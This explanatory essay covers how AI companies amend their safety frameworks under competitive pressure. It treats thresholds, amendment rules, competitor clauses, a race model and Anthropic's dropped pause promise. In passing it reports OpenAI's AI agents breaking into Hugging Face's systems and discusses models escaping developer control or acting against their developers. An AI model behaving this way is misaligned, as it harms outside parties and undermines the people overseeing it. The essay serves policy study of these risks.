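# How AI Companies Revise Their Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure

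## What safety frameworks promise and how companies amend them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will handle the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe. The developer names the dangers it will test for, such as help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks, says how capable a model must be for the developer to treat the danger as real, and describes the safeguards it will then require. Companies write these frameworks themselves and limit them to the worst outcomes. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, "severe harm" starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

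Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first of these safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Days later, at an international summit in Seoul, a larger group of developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish such frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the second version of its framework as a contribution to that effort. By the time the evaluation organisation METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published frameworks. The other nine were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation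 GovAI, Williams and Freund count the frameworks among the foundations of AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### From capability threshold to release decision

Most frameworks center on an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability, called a capability threshold, then the developer must have specified safeguards in place. OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the late summer of 2026 shows how the threshold and safeguards connect.

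OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of the three areas it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new kind of route. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can use tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

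OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers before deploying it, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study by outsiders. It weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a score alone doesn't determine the decision. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, after several evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

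A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, because people inside the company, or the model itself, could cause harm. But for Critical cyber capability, OpenAI's 2025 framework listed no safeguards and instead required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the evidence about Astra arrived while the update was still under way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the rewrite on the day OpenAI published its preliminary evidence, and put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

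For the release decision, staff write a Safeguards Report that sets out how severe harm could occur, which safeguard blocks each route, how well it works and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and may accept the remaining risk or act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI made stronger safeguards a condition of releasing Astra.

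Thresholds leave a good deal to interpretation, as three companies' descriptions of nearly the same danger show. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices "meaningful" help that lets them create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a comparable threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "Critical Capability Level" for models that help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Each company decides for itself what counts as meaningful, significant or severe. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical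 levels to give early warning, and may move an alert threshold if it judges that a model that reached it is still far from the critical level. A company can therefore change the point at which safeguards begin without amending its framework.

Anthropic's framework no longer has the simple if-then form it pioneered. The first version tied each capability level to a set of required protections, the AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. For each threshold, the current version lists what Anthropic plans to do on its own separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company still paused the general release of new advanced models that November.

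### Neighbouring documents

People often mention safety frameworks alongside AI principles and usage policies, which companies also revise. AI principles are statements of values that cover everything a company builds. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* presents the framework as a companion to Google's AI Principles, which guide the company's safety practice in general. Usage policies limit what customers may do with an existing model. Anthropic rewrites its usage policy every year, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered scattered rules on fake accounts and propaganda networks into one section, effective 12 November. A safety framework limits what the developer may build or release, and under what protection, so a developer that weakens its framework loosens the limits on its own conduct.

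Since 2026, OpenAI has also had a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its threshold for harm is a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, which is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also handles statutory requirements in separate documents. Keeping the documents separate means a company can loosen its voluntary framework without changing the legal one.

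### Who may change the text

Among voluntary frameworks, Anthropic's has the most explicit amendment rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog at the back.

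Under the amendment rule, Anthropic consults the Trust about changes, but the Trust cannot veto them. The same policy does let the Trust veto the choice of outside reviewers for the company's risk reports, so the weaker wording in the amendment rule is probably deliberate. The rule also sets no waiting period, so Anthropic may announce a change and apply it on the same day.

Anthropic documents its RSP revisions well by industry standards, but there is a large gap in its records of the two biggest. Its website keeps every version of the policy, with a dated summary of each change and, for some versions, a redline, which is a copy that marks every insertion and deletion (Anthropic, 2026). Of the seven revisions up to version 3.3, four fairly small ones have a redline: 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. The two largest, 2.0 in October 2024 and 3.0 in February 2026, do not. The changelog describes eleven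 changes in 2.0 under separate headings, but its entry for 3.0 is only two sentences, which call the new version a comprehensive rewrite and refer the reader to the announcement, where Anthropic (2026) gives its reasons. Readers who want to know exactly what the rewrite removed have to compare the two texts themselves. Williams and Freund did so and found that the new policy had dropped some risk categories without explanation.

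Anthropic has since started reporting changes in other documents too. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report. The company also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are not hard commitments, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals it has completed or substantially altered. Changes to the Roadmap do not count as amendments to the RSP, even though some of the plans in the RSP's table now come from the Roadmap.

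At OpenAI, the chief executive has more power over amendments. The beta framework assigned a Preparedness team to maintain the document and recommend changes. Under version 2, dated 15 April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board may reverse the decision, as with decisions to release a model. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year. Version 2 contains a changelog of twelve entries, but no rule requires OpenAI to write a changelog or publish a redline for the next version.

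OpenAI sets stricter rules for amending its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework names the officers who may propose an update and puts the legal department in charge of the process. Material changes go to two boards or board committees for oversight, and OpenAI must publish them with its justifications within 30 days, a deadline that follows from statutory duties.

Google commits to reviewing its safety framework every year, or earlier if it has reason to think that the framework or its own compliance with it has materially weakened. Staff assess both, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. The framework does not name those bodies or identify who makes the final decision. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall but calls its new governance section thin. It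 also notes that Google issued no press release for this version, although it had for every earlier one. Version 3.1 lists its six changes, but the same list gives only a date and a link for versions 2.0 and 3.0.

### Living documents and the direction of change

Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents, and Google writes that it expects its own to "evolve substantially". They have good reason to expect changes, because they wrote thresholds for models that did not exist yet and tests for abilities that nobody had measured, and some of this was bound to be wrong. Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026 and admits that the concept has proved hard to define. A developer that could never correct its framework would end up following rules it knew were mistaken, or quietly ignoring them.

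An if-then commitment is useful because it is settled in advance. It is meant to hold when a model is finished, rivals are releasing theirs and the safeguards are late. If the company can rewrite the "then" once the "if" comes true, outsiders have only a forecast of its conduct, which it can revise at will. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that readers could easily take it for "binding ourselves to the mast". When a company can amend its framework, how far outsiders can rely on its promises depends on whether its past amendments have strengthened or weakened them.

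A revision weakens a framework when it allows something the earlier text forbade or drops a duty, and tightens it when it forbids something the earlier text allowed or adds a duty. One new version often does both, so the labels apply to individual clauses. For example, Anthropic previously had to give its fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 of its RSP, from July 2026, reduced this requirement to at least 200 employees. In the same version, Anthropic also committed to disclosing every redaction in the public copy.

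Neither label shows whether a change was wise. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, which is a weakening by the definition above. Anthropic argued that the quarterly schedule had pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. This is plausible, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient would give the same explanation.

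A company can weaken its safety commitments without changing any threshold by promising to limit marginal risk instead of absolute risk. Absolute risk is the total chance of severe harm from a developer's model, regardless of what other developers release. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what rivals' existing models already make possible. Suppose a model can coach a novice through making a pathogen, and a competitor then releases an equally helpful model with no safeguards. The first model's absolute risk is unchanged, but its marginal risk has fallen to almost nothing. If its developer promised only to keep marginal risk low, it can now keep that promise with far weaker safeguards.

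## Clauses that tie safeguards to what rivals release

In April 2025, OpenAI added marginal-risk reasoning to its Preparedness Framework in a passage of less than half a page. This competitor clause makes the safeguards OpenAI requires of itself depend partly on what other developers do. OpenAI listed it eleventh of twelve changes in the changelog and called it a clarification. Anthropic adopted the same idea in stages. In 2023 it made an exception for rivals' conduct only in an emergency, in 2024 it widened the exception, and in 2026 it reorganised the whole policy around competition.

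### OpenAI's clause and its four conditions

OpenAI's clause applies when a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability in one of OpenAI's tracked areas, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk of severe harm and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires, but only in the same capability area, so a rival's biology model without such safeguards would not justify relaxing OpenAI's cybersecurity protections.

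OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers only rivals that release such a model, while the framework itself also covers rivals that have developed one but not released it. The difference matters for the first of the four conditions because OpenAI can test a released model far more easily than one inside another company.

| Condition | Who judges it | What outsiders can check |
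|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rigorously confirms that the rival has changed the risk landscape | OpenAI | The rival's released model and published safeguards, but not an unreleased model |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment | OpenAI makes the statement | Whether a statement exists, but not whether OpenAI adjusted without one |
| The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | OpenAI | Whatever reasoning OpenAI publishes |
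| OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's | OpenAI, which must share information to support the claim | The information OpenAI shares |

The clause doesn't name a special reviewer, so OpenAI would decide through the same process it uses for a release. The Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but none of the conditions requires one.

The fourth condition is hard to apply without a way to measure which safeguards are "more protective". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rated the new framework above the old one but objected that OpenAI generally gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A developer that hasn't said how confident it must be in its own safeguards will struggle to show that they are more protective than a rival's.

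The fourth condition also compares only safeguards, while the danger depends on capability too. The High level covers a wide range, so a rival whose model barely reaches it could trigger the clause for a far more capable OpenAI model. Even with slightly better safeguards, the OpenAI model might still be the more dangerous of the two, and only the third condition would guard against this.

OpenAI set no end date for an adjustment. If the fourth condition is a continuing duty, OpenAI would have to raise its safeguards again whenever the rival improved its own, but the company did not promise to keep checking.

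OpenAI has apparently never invoked the clause; no acknowledgement of an adjustment had come to light by early December 2026. The release of Astra, its first Critical model, would have been an obvious occasion, but OpenAI defended the release by citing its own safeguards, not by arguing that rivals already offered the same capability. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), compared with 59% for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The clause may change when OpenAI finishes revising the framework.

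The same framework also uses marginal-risk reasoning in a step that the four conditions don't cover. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those rivals protect them. The group could therefore find safeguards sufficient partly because rivals had already raised the baseline. OpenAI would have nothing to announce, since it would not formally have lowered a requirement. So the absence of an announcement doesn't prove that rivals' releases have had no effect on OpenAI's decisions.

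### Anthropic's move from an exception to a default

Anthropic started from nearly the opposite position. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other advanced AI systems. Anthropic could lower a model's safety level if defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available. But to avoid a "race to the bottom", a footnote barred it from counting other companies' language models as part of that availability. If a rival's model could already teach someone to make a weapon, Anthropic's model still needed the same protection.

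The 2023 policy did contain one exception for rivals' conduct, which Williams and Freund quote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, where AI would help with the defence. At the time, IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of the policy with government guidance by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called this a "narrow case" and noted that it was the only place where Anthropic mentioned communicating with governments.

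In October 2024 Anthropic changed its condition for lowering safeguards from an emergency to something much closer to ordinary competition. Williams and Freund report that under the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause no longer required the other developer to be malicious or catastrophe to be imminent. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

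The wider exception applied to demanding duties. If Anthropic could not put in place the required safeguards or an adequate interim substitute, it committed to withdraw the model from use, or to delete its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) if the problem was security. Williams and Freund conclude that the exception made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle, although many readers took them as firm.

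The 2024 version also compared models with other tools in one of its ordinary tests. To deploy a model at the ASL-3 level, Anthropic had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Unlike the 2023 footnote, the test itself did not exclude rivals' models from those tools.

Version 3.0 (February 2026) put the commitments about rivals in Appendix A and dropped the promise to pause. The current version, 3.4, describes three scenarios.

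In the first case, Anthropic is in the lead. It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second, competitors have strong safety measures. This applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary.

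The third scenario, "general upleveling", applies to models of any capability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection, and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result. It does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

These duties apply less often than they first appear to. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Either the model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress must have accelerated dramatically, probably for reasons connected with automation. Only the third scenario can apply to models below that threshold. The first two can apply above it, but neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Yet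 Anthropic gives that kind of race as its reason for the rewrite, while acknowledging that such a race "has not yet arisen". In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic added that it might consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It now says it "would strongly consider" this, which leaves the decision open.

The default has therefore reversed. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started from strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower level and promises stronger safeguards only if other companies adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic remains unconditionally committed to the ASL-3 safeguards it already had in place.

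The reversal also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which will often be the case because developers keep their unreleased models and much of their security work secret. On paper, OpenAI's clause lets the company relax its strong safeguards only after confirming that a rival is careless, so they stay in place when it is uncertain. If a company instead starts from weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only on strong evidence that its rivals are careful, uncertainty leaves the weaker ones in place. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

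Anthropic has stricter procedures than OpenAI for arguments about marginal risk. Its periodic Risk Reports must estimate absolute risk, and it promises to say when it considers a model significantly dangerous, even if the model adds little to the danger from everyone else's. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, and describe both the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which gives the Trust a veto that it lacks over amendments to the policy. OpenAI's advisory group can take rivals into account in an ordinary review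 without any of these steps.

### Baselines at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have brought rivals into their frameworks less visibly. In the second version of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the industry and warned that it might adopt them only if other developers adopted similar ones. This is broader than OpenAI's clause because it has no list of conditions. But Google's current biology threshold measures how much a model helps compared with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't push a Google model back below it.

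Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) sets a threshold that depends on what is already available. Meta treats a model as critical, and stops developing it, if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. A model that only matches what a competitor already offers arguably enables nothing uniquely. If Meta counts competitors' models among the existing alternatives, it needs no separate competitor clause, because the threshold already accounts for what rivals release.

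OpenAI drew its criteria partly from Meta's framework but chose a firmer baseline for deciding which dangers to track. It asks whether someone could already cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. Rivals' models affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient but not which dangers qualify for tracking.

In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made release conditional on its model answering fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. This threshold does not change when a competitor releases a model. However, a low rate of answers on a chosen set of questions is a poor guide to how much harm the model's remaining answers could do.

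### Why a race wears down safety

The case for competitor clauses depends on the claim that AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes in its title. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity,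 so when e is 1 the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by d. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level and e is how much less the runner-up values a safe win by the leader than its own. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. Overtaking is better for it whenever s is greater than d/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

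With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader sets safety at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader cuts safety because a close rival would otherwise find it worthwhile to cut even more, even though nobody in this model wants a disaster or misjudges the odds.

The number of teams also affects how much safety each one chooses. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of n teams chooses a safety level of m/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where m is the top of the range of possible capabilities. If m and e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the race becomes more dangerous when the teams learn one another's capabilities.

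Appendix A's first scenario resembles the leader's strategy in this model. Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety, but only until the lead is gone. The second scenario relies on conditional promises, which teams in the model cannot make. If every developer credibly promised to match the safeguards of careful rivals, a developer would gain less by cutting safety, because doing so would also release its rivals from their promises. This only works if developers can see one another's safeguards. Anthropic says it intends to invest in "legible demonstrations" that it prioritises safety, and its second scenario depends on its rivals doing the same.

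A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival does may discourage a rival that wants to keep its advantage, but if the rival cuts its safeguards anyway, the clause lets the cut spread. The race model can't show how much harm this does, because it has only one winner and only the winner's safety matters. In practice several companies release comparable models within months of one another, and each model carries its own risk.

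### An illustrative calculation

To illustrate how the conditions work with invented numbers, suppose five developers each have a powerful model. One is careless, and its model has a 4% chance of causing a severe disaster. The other four hold their risk to 1% each. A simple sum gives a total risk of 4 + 4 × 1 = 8%.

Suppose each of the four may relax its safeguards until its risk reaches 90% of the worst rival's, or 3.6%. Each is still safer than the careless developer. If all four do so, their risks and the careless developer's add up to 4% + 4 × 3.6% = 18.4%. A simple sum slightly overstates the chance of at least one disaster. If the five risks are independent, that chance rises from 7.8% to 17.1%.

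OpenAI's first, second and fourth conditions would allow this, because the careless rival exists, the four developers can all announce what they are doing, and 3.6% is more protective than 4%. Only the third condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, could prevent it. Whether it does depends on what each developer compares the new risk with, which becomes clear if the four relax their safeguards one after another.

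| Developers that have relaxed | Sum of risks | Increase over the previous sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | |
| One | 10.6% | 32.5% |
| Two | 13.2% | 24.5% |
| Three | 15.8% | 19.7% |
| Four | 18.4% | 16.5% |

If the first developer takes the existing 8% as its baseline, its decision raises the total by almost a third, which the third condition should forbid. If it instead compares its model with the careless rival's, it can argue that a model with a 4% risk already exists and that its own, at 3.6%, makes nothing worse, so the third condition stops nobody. Even a developer that uses the total as its baseline has an easier case if others have relaxed their safeguards first, because each step adds the same 2.6 percentage points to a larger total. The proportional increase for the fourth developer is half that for the first.

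The calculation also assumes that risks add up, and sometimes they don't. If all the danger comes from one group of attackers who will use whichever model is easiest to abuse, the overall risk stays close to the careless developer's 4% whether or not the others relax their safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is sound in that case, because safeguards on other models do little while attackers can use the careless developer's model instead.

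But even here, relaxing safeguards increases risk later if the careless developer reduces its own risk to 1%, because attackers then move on to the next easiest model. The overall risk falls to about 1% if the other four developers have kept their safeguards, but if they have relaxed them, it falls only to 3.6% until they restore them.

Risks are more likely to add up when the danger comes from the models themselves. A model that escapes its developer's control is a separate hazard from any other company's model, and strict monitoring at one company still prevents accidents there even if another company does no monitoring. OpenAI's framework covers both malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. The clause applies to both in the same way, although marginal-risk reasoning is much stronger for malicious users than for misaligned models.

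Developers may also misjudge their rivals' risk. Suppose two developers each keep their risk at 90% of what they believe the other's to be, and each overestimates the other's risk by 25%. Each then allows itself 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times the other's true risk, so the level rises by 12.5% every time one of them adjusts. Both can sincerely say they are the more careful one. A 10% margin prevents this increase only while overestimates stay below about 11%, and current methods for estimating catastrophic risk are far less precise than that. The third condition could stop the increase, provided each developer notices that the total is rising.

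### The dispute over unilateral restraint

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superhuman AI, said in response to OpenAI's April 2025 revision that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI says it promised to stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. The calculation above partly supports Tegmark's concern, because staying slightly above the worst developer keeps OpenAI from becoming the worst but doesn't prevent a large decline in the industry's average.

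IAPS had already argued in its comparison that an absolute risk threshold would be better, and that a government agency or an industry body should define it. An absolute threshold avoids the problem of baselines, because a developer at 3.6% fails a limit of 1% whatever its competitors do. It would also require a measure of risk that companies could agree on, and Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

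Williams and Freund object that if a developer can escape a costly safeguard by showing that its model adds little to existing risk, it has a reason to argue that the added risk is small even when it isn't. The people estimating that risk work for the company, which benefits from a low estimate. Anthropic reduces this problem by requiring approval from the board and the Trust, although both would still rely largely on the company's own analysis.

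The main reply is that one developer's restraint may not help the world and may even harm it. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, who disliked the 2026 revision at first, accept that this collective action problem is real.

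OpenAI's clause rests on a different argument, that its safeguards may achieve less once a rival offers the same dangerous capability without safeguards. That could justify removing a safeguard that has become pointless, but not building a more capable model. Anthropic argues that careful developers need to stay at the frontier, which could justify going ahead even when its safeguards would have prevented real harm. Anthropic's argument is therefore more permissive. It also depends on claims that are hard to check: that the company is more careful than those who would overtake it (which any developer can believe about itself), that it would lose its position by slowing down, and that its influence at the frontier is worth the risk it adds.

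A company can also slow down without losing its place. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that it would soon release Astra. The episode suggests that a developer can exercise some caution on its own without falling behind, and that how much depends on the size of its lead, as in the race model. It doesn't refute Anthropic's argument, because a delay of a few weeks sets a company back much less than the open-ended pause that Anthropic fears.

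Supporters and critics of competitor clauses come closest to agreement on the need for outside rules. If acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, a rule that binds them all solves that problem and removes it as an excuse. Williams and Freund think Anthropic lobbies less for such rules than its own reasoning requires. In September 2026, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in a podcast interview quoted by Axios that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt to new capabilities.

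## Withdrawing the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It replaced the promise with a short list of measures it would take alone, a more ambitious list of measures it thought the whole industry should take, and new duties to report on its models' risks. Many readers called this a broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks promises of this kind were never a good idea.

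### What the earlier versions promised

Anthropic's 2023 policy said in bold type near the front that the company would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, gave the aim as keeping risks "below acceptable levels", which is a limit on absolute risk. The sentence stating that aim doesn't mention competitors.

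The exception for careless rivals, which Anthropic widened in 2024, came much later in the document. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that it would add little to the danger if a rival had already created it. But if Anthropic reached a threshold first, under the old text it could continue without the safeguards only by amending the policy.

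Anthropic's staff often described the promise as firmer than that. In 2023 a critic complained online that the policy didn't say when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read the document. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. According to Habryka, some of them also said that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't.

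Hubinger now says the 2023 reply was about where the lines were and was not a claim that Anthropic would never move them. The conversations Habryka describes were mostly private, so outsiders have only one side's account of them. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely concedes the point. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Thomas writes that much of the first policy's text and many staff statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look far more ironclad than they now are. Thomas calls this poor judgement and admits to a share in it. As an employee, Thomas had little to gain from saying so, so the admission is better evidence than either side's reading of the old text.

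Karnofsky's position has been more consistent. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and METR's proposal already suggested an escape clause for a developer whose rivals rushed ahead. He says a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and that the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards quickly, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

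The promise was never unconditional, and Anthropic always kept the right to amend it. People still had good grounds to rely on it, because the company's employees had told them they could. The timing makes the withdrawal worse, because Anthropic published version 2.2, with the "public commitment" in its first sentence, three months after Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. His was one adviser's proposal, not a company decision, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before it came out. Even so, for about a year people inside the company discussed dropping a promise that outsiders read as firm.

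### Anthropic's reasons for dropping it

In its announcement, Anthropic blamed a combination of ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Its main reason in the policy itself was a collective action problem. Karnofsky added that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. These reasons are not equally good, and some depend on others.

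Anthropic feared a collective action problem in which pausing alone would let careless rivals take the lead. That fear could justify using the old policy's exception, or rewriting it, while keeping the promise to pause when Anthropic was ahead.

Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic ever invoked the exception, nobody would do anything, and other developers would learn that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. Some people had imagined instead that the announcement would alarm the public and governments into acting. He thought a reasoned revision, made before any threshold forced it, would set a less damaging example.

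Karnofsky also rejects the idea that the race is mainly a coordination problem, and thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. If so, promises to match careful rivals won't change much, and Karnofsky expects the commitments in Appendix A to have fairly small benefits and downsides. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, therefore has less faith in conditional cooperation than the policy's text suggests.

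Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, it could show governments and other companies clear evidence of danger. In biology, the evidence was less clear. Its models came to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, and it therefore turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But passing quick tests doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a weapon in practice. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

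This is a good reason to doubt that a threshold can serve as an alarm for the rest of the world, but a weaker reason to stop using thresholds to trigger safeguards. Since October 2024 Anthropic had required itself to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and to apply the safeguards if it couldn't. It followed that rule in biology. Ambiguity becomes a serious problem when the next safeguard is so demanding that acting on doubt means a long halt. Karnofsky thought that pausing on ambiguous evidence would look like crying wolf.

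Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes from press coverage, accepted that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the models, but worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that causes alarm. This becomes more likely as it gets harder to tell when a model has become dangerous.

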